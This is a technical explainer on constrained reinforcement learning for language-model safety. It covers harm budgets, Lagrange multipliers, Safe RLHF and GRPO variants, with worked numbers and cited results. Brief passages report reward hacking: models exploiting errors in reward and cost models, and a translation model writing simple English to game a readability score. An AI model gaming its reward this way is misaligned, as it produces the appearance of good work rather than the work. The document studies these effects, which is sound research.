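# Harm Budgets and Lagrange Multipliers in Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)

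## Background: budgets, multipliers and group-relative training

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a separate program scores them, and an optimizer changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it to train models to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. These aims conflict on some prompts, so developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. One way to decide is to set a harm budget, which is the highest average harm that training may allow. An automatic rule then strengthens or weakens the penalty on harm until the model meets the budget. The strength of the penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, a tool from constrained optimization.

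Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. According to Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), it has since become the dominant algorithm of its type for fine-tuning language models. Adding a harm budget to GRPO alters only the reward, but it is difficult because a multiplier is an absolute quantity, while GRPO learns by comparing responses within small groups.

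### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Harmful compliance means helping with a harmful request. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) counts a response as harmful only if it gives "substantive, actionable help", not if it discusses the subject without helping. Over-refusal means refusing or evading a legitimate request. Evaluators measure harmful compliance on harmful prompts and over-refusal on benign ones. A model can easily bring harmful compliance to zero by refusing every request, or over-refusal to zero by answering every request.

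The simplest way to balance the two is a fixed penalty. Let r be the reward, which measures how good a response is, and c the cost, which measures how harmful it is and comes from a separate model or classifier, the scorer. The developer picks a weight w and trains on r − wc. Han observes that operators think in rates rather than weights. They want harmful compliance and over-refusal each held to a few percent, but a weight found by trial runs produces a point on the trade-off curve "that nobody chose". Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) likewise argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, in reinforcement learning in general, no straightforward relation connects a weight to the resulting behavior, and tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

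### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process: an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. In the correspondence that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is a score for the finished response. The policy, π, is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit on its average:

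maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples, and d is the budget. Girgis and colleagues use yes-or-no costs, with c = 1 for a violation and c = 0 otherwise, because d can then be read as a violation rate. With a graded cost between 0 and 1, d is harder to interpret, since an average of 0.10 might come from one fully harmful response in ten or from ten slightly harmful ones. In either case, the budget restricts only the average, so it does not protect any single user.

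### The Lagrangian and the dual update

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ that cannot go below zero:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d)

Minimizing L over λ for a fixed policy shows why this captures the constrained problem. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without limit. If the policy stays within the budget, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals E[r]. Maximizing this minimum over policies therefore selects the one with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget.

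Training algorithms work from the other side and alternate between two steps. In the policy step they hold λ fixed and improve the policy. The product λd does not depend on the policy, so this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc, and any algorithm will serve. In the dual update they hold the policy fixed, measure the average cost on recent responses, and move the multiplier:

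λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes, and the max is a projection that keeps λ from going negative. With a budget of 0.10, a step size of 0.5 and a current multiplier of 1, a measured cost of 0.30 raises λ by 0.5 × 0.20, to 1.10. A cost of 0.26 in the next batch raises it to 1.18, and a later batch at 0.04 lowers it by only 0.03. Unless λ hits zero or the upper limit that many implementations set, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of cost minus budget over all batches so far. The multiplier can therefore stay high for some time after the cost has dropped below the budget.

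Subtracting d makes the rule a budget. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trains a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery must end a trip near a target charge. Its multiplier grows by an amount proportional to the average violation when there is one, and shrinks by a fixed percentage when there is none. That rule also strengthens and relaxes a penalty, but its equilibrium is zero violations beyond the tolerance band.

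In theory, the policy step should run to completion before each dual update. That takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually update the policy and the multiplier in parallel, with the policy changing faster. Paternain and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small navigation problem in which an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used the unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for every step spent elsewhere. Solving the policy step exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, closed the gap to the theoretical optimum. With a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends near zero. Both agents learned to take the safe bridge.

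Paternain and colleagues justify this by proving that finding the best policy for each λ, and then the λ that makes this best value smallest, gives exactly the value of the original constrained problem. The result needs bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet the budget with room to spare. The proof uses the fact that any two policies can be mixed into a third whose average reward and average cost lie at any chosen point between theirs. The attainable combinations of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. For neural networks, a gap remains between the two values, in proportion to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. The convergence result also assumes that the policy step comes close to the best policy for each λ, which is a demanding assumption for a language model after a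 few dozen gradient steps.

### What the multiplier measures

At the optimum, either the multiplier is zero or the policy uses the whole budget. This is complementary slackness, which Boyd states in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture09* as the multiplier being zero or "the constraint is tight". To prove it, let π★ be the best policy within the budget, with reward R★ and cost C★, and let λ★ be the optimal multiplier. The highest value of the Lagrangian at λ★ is at least its value at π★, which is R★ − λ★(C★ − d). This is at least R★, because λ★ ≥ 0 and C★ ≤ d. By the theorem above, the highest value equals R★, so both inequalities are equalities and λ★(C★ − d) = 0.

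If the policy that maximizes reward already stays under the budget, each dual update lowers λ until the projection stops it at zero. Training then proceeds as though there were no constraint.

When the budget does bind, λ★ is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the budget loosens. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* give the economic version, in which the multiplier on a scarce raw material is what a firm would pay for one more unit of it. For a harm budget, λ★ = 2 means that raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the best attainable average reward by about 0.02. For larger changes, Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives a one-sided bound. Loosening the budget by u raises the best attainable reward by at most λ★u, while tightening it by u lowers that reward by at least λ★u. A high multiplier therefore means that a small change in the budget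 has a large effect on helpfulness.

The multiplier λ is measured in reward per unit of cost. If someone multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the costs alone, the optimal λ goes up tenfold and the best policy stays the same. A fixed weight would have to be retuned by hand after such a change, or after a change in the mix of prompts, whereas a budget keeps its meaning. Paternain and colleagues point out that weights and budgets trace the same frontier of possible trade-offs, so in principle a budget can't reach any outcome that weights can't. With a budget, the operator sets the permitted harm rate and training determines the weight.

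Fixing the multiplier at its optimal value, λ★, is no substitute for updating it throughout training, because a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ★ may still exceed the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the reasoning behind the fixed-multiplier approach, which is to find λ★ and then solve an ordinary problem with that weight. Suppose that complying with a request earns reward 1 at cost 1, refusing earns 0 at cost 0, and the budget is 0.10. The best policy complies a tenth of the time. The optimal multiplier is 1, and at λ = 1 both choices are worth exactly zero, so a policy that always complies maximizes the Lagrangian just as well as the best policy does. When λ is slightly below 1, the best response is to comply every time, and when it is slightly above 1, the best response is to refuse every time. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual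 Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) states the general point that the policies that maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier and the policies that solve the constrained problem are different sets.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm Safe RLHF uses to train language models under a harm budget. Both methods multiply each change to the model by an advantage, a number that measures how much better or worse a response did than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

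They differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. Shen and colleagues estimate that using a critic roughly doubles memory and computation, since it has to match the language model in capacity. The critic is also hard to train well because, as Shao and colleagues note, it must make accurate predictions at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

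GRPO drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, scores them, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ.

Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt and they earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages stay the same if every reward is multiplied by ten, if every response earns an extra 5 points, or if the four rewards are as close together as 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group's scores.

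The advantages then enter the objective that GRPO maximizes:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula |oᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current model assigns to token t of that response, divided by the probability under the model that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training reuses the same samples for several updates. The clip, which GRPO inherits from PPO, limits this drift. The objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a response with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for one with a negative advantage. With ε = 0.2, if a token in a positive-advantage response had probability 0.30 when it was sampled, raising that probability past 0.36 brings no further gain. The min makes the limit one-sided, so if an update has moved a token's probability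 in the wrong direction, the gradient that would correct it remains.

The last term penalizes distance from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO for language models subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, outside the advantage, so it is not divided by the group's standard deviation. If a developer subtracts a harm penalty from the reward, that penalty is part of the advantage and does get divided.

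Shao and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model with one kind of reward and no constraint. They sampled 64 responses per question, set β = 0.04 and made one update per batch of samples. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

### Absolute multipliers and relative advantages

Other algorithms, such as RLOO, also work without a critic. RLOO only subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which Shen and colleagues say "strips out the reward scale". That may do little damage when there is a single reward whose scale is arbitrary.

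The meaning of a multiplier depends on the scales of reward and cost. With λ = 2, one unit of cost offsets two units of reward. The dual update adjusts λ by comparing the average cost, in absolute terms, with the budget. GRPO then subtracts each group's mean and divides by its spread before updating the model. If all four sampled responses to a harmful prompt comply, with identical rewards and identical costs, they raise the average cost and the dual update raises λ in response, but their advantages are zero at any value of λ. When the responses in a group differ, the effect of a higher λ on the model depends on where in the calculation the division takes place.

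## Safe RLHF: harm as a cost under a budget, trained with PPO

Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, brought the harm budget into language-model training. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added a separate learned score for harm and a multiplier that keeps the average harm score under a limit. The preprint appeared in October 2023, and all its experiments use a seven-billion-parameter model from that year. The results are dated, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 were still building on the method and using it as their baseline.

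### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The workers then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that starts to give advice ranks higher for helpfulness, and the one that refuses ranks higher for harmlessness.

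A crowdworker who gives a single overall ranking has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more, and people differ on that. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety judgments, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, R. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, its loss is

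−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other one's. The cost model, C, learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with y₁ now standing for the more harmful response, but its loss has two extra terms:

−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(x, y₂) )

Here, s is +1 if the workers labeled the response harmful and −1 if they labeled it harmless. The extra terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it. At a cost of 2, a harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss, while a harmless one adds 2.13.

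A budget needs these terms because the ranking term depends only on the difference between two costs for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to that prompt would leave the ranking term unchanged. A model trained on rankings alone therefore has no fixed zero, and an average of its costs over many prompts has no clear meaning. When Dai and colleagues trained such a model on the first round's data, it matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, while the full cost model matched 95.62%. The full model also ranked pairs more accurately (74.47% against 69.5%).

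Safe RLHF also tested the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less, which suggests that a scorer has to grade harm as well as detect it. The comparison covers one classifier and one model.

### The objective and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues' stated aim is to maximize reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, point out that this is hard to solve with a neural network, because it restricts every response the model could possibly give. Safe RLHF replaces it with a limit on the average:

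maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

The paper's "d" is the budget with its sign reversed. The budget, in the cost model's own units, was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Going by the classification terms alone, a response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful. An average cost of −3 does not imply that 5% of responses are harmful, because individual costs can be far above or below the average.

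The multiplier follows this rule, where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d)

This is the ordinary dual update applied to ln λ. The extra factor of λ appears because the derivative of λ(C̄ − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(C̄ − d). An exponential is always positive, so λ needs no projection to keep it from going negative, and the penalty never disappears completely.

Working in logarithms also makes λ change faster when it is already large. Suppose α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the budget. The plain rule with the same step size would add 0.08 to λ whatever its value. The logarithmic rule raises λ from 1 to 1.08, from 4 to 5.5, and from 0.1 to only 0.1008, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero takes a long time to recover. The moving average smooths out differences between batches but adds a delay that can contribute to swings.

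### How PPO combines reward and cost

The reward and cost models score only finished responses, so every token before the last one gets a score of zero from each. Safe RLHF then adds the KL penalty at every token. If kₜ is the logarithm of the policy's probability for token t divided by the reference model's, the training signals are

reward: rₜ − βkₜ  cost: cₜ + βkₜ

PPO computes separate advantages for reward (A_R) and cost (A_C). It uses generalized advantage estimation, which sums a critic's prediction errors from each token onward and gives less weight to distant ones. This requires one critic for reward and another for cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) describes both critics in its variant of the algorithm. Training involves six networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model,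 the cost model and the two critics.

The combined advantage is

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The same formula appears in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a general library for constrained reinforcement learning. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 4 the cost has four fifths of the weight. Raising λ therefore shifts training toward lowering the cost without making the updates ever larger.

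The division also explains why the KL penalty appears in both signals. Combining them gives

[ (rₜ − βkₜ) − λ(cₜ + βkₜ) ] / (1 + λ) = (rₜ − λcₜ)/(1 + λ) − βkₜ

so the penalty keeps its full weight β at every value of λ.

The paper's equations differ from SafePO's only in clipping the reward and cost terms separately before subtracting. PPO's clip is one-sided, and subtracting the clipped cost term makes the clip apply on the wrong side. It no longer stops an update from lowering a harmful token's probability too far, and it blocks the correction when that probability has risen. Combining the advantages before clipping avoids the problem.

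The KL penalty also makes the constrained problem easier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact best policy for a fixed λ and a fixed KL weight β. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Its average cost never rises as λ increases.

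In the earlier example, complying earns reward 1 at cost 1, refusing earns 0 at cost 0, and the best response switches from complying to refusing as λ passes 1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that complies half the time, the best policy complies 50% of the time at λ = 1, 27% at 1.1, 10% at about 1.22 and less than 1% at 1.5. A single value of λ can now meet a budget of 0.10 exactly, but a small error in λ still changes the model's behavior a great deal. Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ makes the KL penalty relatively stronger as λ rises, so compliance falls more slowly and reaches 10% at about λ = 1.56.

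### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. In each round they sampled responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran PPO with the multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to get harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that succeeded.

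| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompts from attacks | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs, both safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Response pairs, one safe and one unsafe | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Response pairs, both unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
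| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

In every round, only 11% to 18% of the pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. The graded cost model can still give two unsafe responses different scores, which a yes-or-no cost could not. The cost model became less accurate after the first round and misclassified about one response in seven, which limits how precisely its average measures real harm.

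Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model after round three. Human evaluators also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means evaluators would prefer its responses about 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

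These are large improvements on a weak starting model. They come from the whole procedure, including new data in each round and attacks on the model before the second and third, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from different points in a run and kept one that had trained enough without starting to exploit errors in the reward and cost models, so λ may not have settled by that checkpoint. They measured helpfulness by preference and didn't measure a refusal rate on benign prompts, so the results don't show how much over-refusal remained.

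### The adaptive multiplier against fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with what they call reward shaping, which uses R − νC with a fixed ν. They tried ν values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Values of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and values of 5 or more did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than either.

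The paper also plots λ and the moving-average cost over about 300 steps of the first round, with λ on a scale from 0 to 6 and the cost between roughly 2 and −6. According to Dai and colleagues, the method lowers the multiplier once the model satisfies the constraint, which avoids over-optimizing for harmlessness. A fixed weight can't do this because it applies the same pressure whether the model gives harmful answers half the time or hardly ever.

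It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain after a finer search. The experiment tested no weights between 2 and 5, and Paternain and colleagues' theory implies that weights and budgets can reach the same trade-offs. In practice, though, seven training runs with hand-picked weights did not match one run that adjusted the weight automatically.

### The objection to average budgets

Limiting only the average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a budget of 0, even though the second answer is unsafe.

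They found the same thing in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under an average constraint did not make it safer, because the model already met the constraint. In another experiment, they applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Its average cost fell to −6.92, under the budget of 0, but the cost model still classified 23% of its responses as unsafe.

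Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) addresses this problem by replacing each cost with max(C, 0), so a safe response gets no extra credit for being even safer. PPO trains on reward alone for safe responses and on reward minus weighted cost for unsafe ones. On Llama3.2-3B, the share of safe responses rose from 76.74% under Safe RLHF to 91.46% under RePO. On Alpaca-7B, it rose from 90.58% to 96.08%. When GPT-4 judged Alpaca-7B's responses to a different mix of prompts, it rated only 51.16% safe under Safe RLHF and 72.03% under RePO.

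RePO drops the budget, though. Its λ rises whenever any response in a batch is unsafe and never comes down, so Peng and colleagues had to cap it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead keeps the limit on average harm, arguing that enforcing safety for each response means training against the worst case, which is brittle. It replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average is over the limit.

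The objection is weaker when the cost is yes-or-no, because a safe response then has a cost of 0 and can't offset a violation. However, a budget of 10% could still go entirely to one kind of harm.

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that it checks the average cost on a limited sample, so a model may meet the budget on its training prompts by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, HC-RLHF adds a safety margin to the measured average, proportional to the standard deviation of the costs. It then uses held-out prompts to compute a statistical upper bound on the average cost, and returns no model if that bound exceeds the budget.

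On Llama3.2-3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran each setting once. In 30 runs on a smaller model with a budget of 0, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. Its guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. The guarantee makes the budget more reliable, but it covers only the average cost, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. The margin discourages widely spread costs, but it shrinks as the number of samples grows.

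RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance) uses the whole distribution of costs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, then compare the new model with a reference model position by position. The constraint requires the total improvement to reach a set amount, and a weighting can make the worst responses count for more.

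The weighting matters because the total counts improvements and ignores positions where the new model is worse. With equal weights, a large gain among answers that were already safe can hide a loss among the most harmful ones. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time. RAD reached 97% when it counted only the worst part of the distribution, but 92% with equal weights and 88% when it concentrated on a single position. The 97% version won fewer comparisons on helpfulness than Safe RLHF did. A constraint on the distribution can therefore answer the objection, provided it gives the most weight to the most harmful answers.

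### What GRPO removes

GRPO can keep Safe RLHF's cost model, its budget and its dual update. It removes two things:

- **Both critics.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts the usual saving as one extra set of model weights, and Safe RLHF has two critics to drop. Without them, training also loses the separate advantage for each token.
- **An advantage on the original scale of reward and cost.** In Safe RLHF, a response whose cost is 4 points worse than predicted has a larger cost advantage than one that is 1 point worse, and λ multiplies that difference. GRPO divides by the spread of the group.

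Training with a multiplier does not require a critic. HC-RLHF and RAD both train without one, using RLOO with two responses per prompt. RLOO leaves advantages in their original units, so λ keeps its meaning.

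## Safety as a fixed reward term in GRPO

Developers generally give GRPO several goals by adding up all the rewards and applying GRPO to the total, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). This is simpler than a harm budget. Safety is one term in the sum, and its weight stays the same throughout training.

### Four scores with equal weights

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give an early example in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. They trained a small scorer to rate each response from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used the unweighted average of the four scores as the reward. Their 7,000 prompts were all attempts to draw out unsafe answers. They trained the language model on 6,000, with four responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and kept 1,000 for evaluation.

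The models were the 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The average safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 on the smallest model, from 0.62 to 0.82 on the middle one and from 0.67 to 0.85 on the largest. Meaningfulness rose by 0.03 or 0.04.

The same scorer supplied the reward and produced these results, so part of the gain may come from models exploiting its errors. But in a small human check on 100 prompts, three annotators also favored the trained 7B model, preferring it in 72% of cases and the original in 10%. The data contained no benign prompts, so the experiment can't measure over-refusal.

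An average lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.9 on politeness, meaningfulness and actionability but only 0.1 on safety, for an average of 0.7. A refusal that scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 on the same four qualities averages 0.675, so GRPO favors the harmful answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly support hard constraints and suggest treating safety as a constraint in future work.

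They also planned to raise the safety weight and continue training if the trained model failed a test on highly sensitive prompts. It passed, so they left the weight unchanged. A dual update instead adjusts the weight automatically throughout training.

### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

GRPO divides the summed reward by its standard deviation within the group, which favors whichever reward varies most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

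(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the total)

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of about 5.1. Their correlations with the total are then 0.20 and 0.98, and the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and earned 0.99 for readability.

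A weight on safety multiplies the standard deviation of the safety score. Its influence therefore depends on how much that score varies among the responses to each prompt, which the developer doesn't control.

### Reward collapse and GDPO

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA identified another problem with this practice of normalizing summed rewards. If two responses to one prompt are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better response scores higher on one reward or on both.

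Their alternative, GDPO, uses per-objective normalization. It standardizes each reward separately within the group, then multiplies by the weights and adds:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (std of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂) / (std of r₂)

It then standardizes these sums across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge. A simpler change is to use unscaled advantages, which subtract the group mean and skip the division. The table compares all three methods with equal weights, before GDPO's batch step.

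| Totals of the two responses | Summed-reward normalization | Unscaled advantages | Per-objective normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Dividing by G would turn every 0.71 into 1.

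Per-objective normalization doesn't help when the two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose two responses are helpful but unsafe, and a third is safe but unhelpful. Each response's rewards sum to 1, so normalizing the sum gives no signal. Liu and colleagues cite this pattern as one where GDPO still produces nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are zero. The safety reward is one minus the helpfulness reward, so the two standardized scores cancel. Harmful prompts often produce something close to this pattern, because the helpful response is the unsafe one.

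Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but not on safety. In the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to choose the right software calls and write them in a required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.18% to 32.81%, and correct formatting from 76.33% to 80.66%. With unscaled advantages, accuracy was 29.26% and the model never learned the format, scoring 0%.

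The mathematics task is closer to a harm budget because it rewarded both correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a high-school competition, a 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time before this training. GRPO cut this to 10.8% and GDPO to 6.5%. Accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% under GRPO, but only to 29.4% under GDPO.

Moderate changes to the weights had little effect. On a 7B model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5 under either method, and rose clearly only at 0.25. They argue that the model maximizes the length reward almost regardless of its weight because writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. Refusing is a similarly easy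 way to earn a safety reward.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changes to the weight then had more predictable effects.

### Violations with a positive advantage

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to GDPO in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* because per-objective normalization still lets good performance outweigh a safety violation. They trained Qwen3.5-9B as a caregiver in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. A separate model flagged serious violations, such as agreeing that a patient should take a second dose of medication.

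The GDPO baseline standardizes five scores, one of them for safety, and adds them to get each conversation's advantage. If five of ten conversations contain a violation, each of those five gets a standardized safety score of −1. A violating conversation that is one standard deviation above average on two of the other scores, and average on the rest, still has an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely.

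Song and colleagues' method, T²-GRPO, applies a veto after normalization. A conversation without a violation keeps its performance advantage, while one with a violation gets an advantage of −16 at every turn, however well it did otherwise. Performance advantages can't go below −5, so every violating conversation ranks below every safe one.

GRPO with summed rewards produced violations in 11.5% of test conversations and GDPO in 7.6%. Adding only the veto to GDPO lowered the rate to 2.8%, while caregiving quality fell slightly from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method, which also adds turn-by-turn rewards and replaces standardized scores with ranks, reached a violation rate of 2.1% and a quality of 0.82. The judge for these results came from a different model family than the one used in training.

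The objection is more serious for more severe harms. A budget above zero permits some violations by design, and a finite multiplier can also leave a violating response with a positive advantage. That may be acceptable for mildly inappropriate answers, but not for dangerous medical advice. The veto suits the second case, but it is a fixed penalty and isn't adjusted to meet a target violation rate.

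### How often a group carries a safety signal

All of these methods of normalization need the responses in a group to differ. With a yes-or-no safety score, that means a mixed group, one with both safe and unsafe responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely. If it samples G responses independently, all of them are safe with probability p^G and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^G. The remaining probability is

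P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table applies this to groups of 4 (used by Li and colleagues), 8 (Chen and colleagues) and 64 (the original GRPO work on mathematics).

| Probability of a safe response | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

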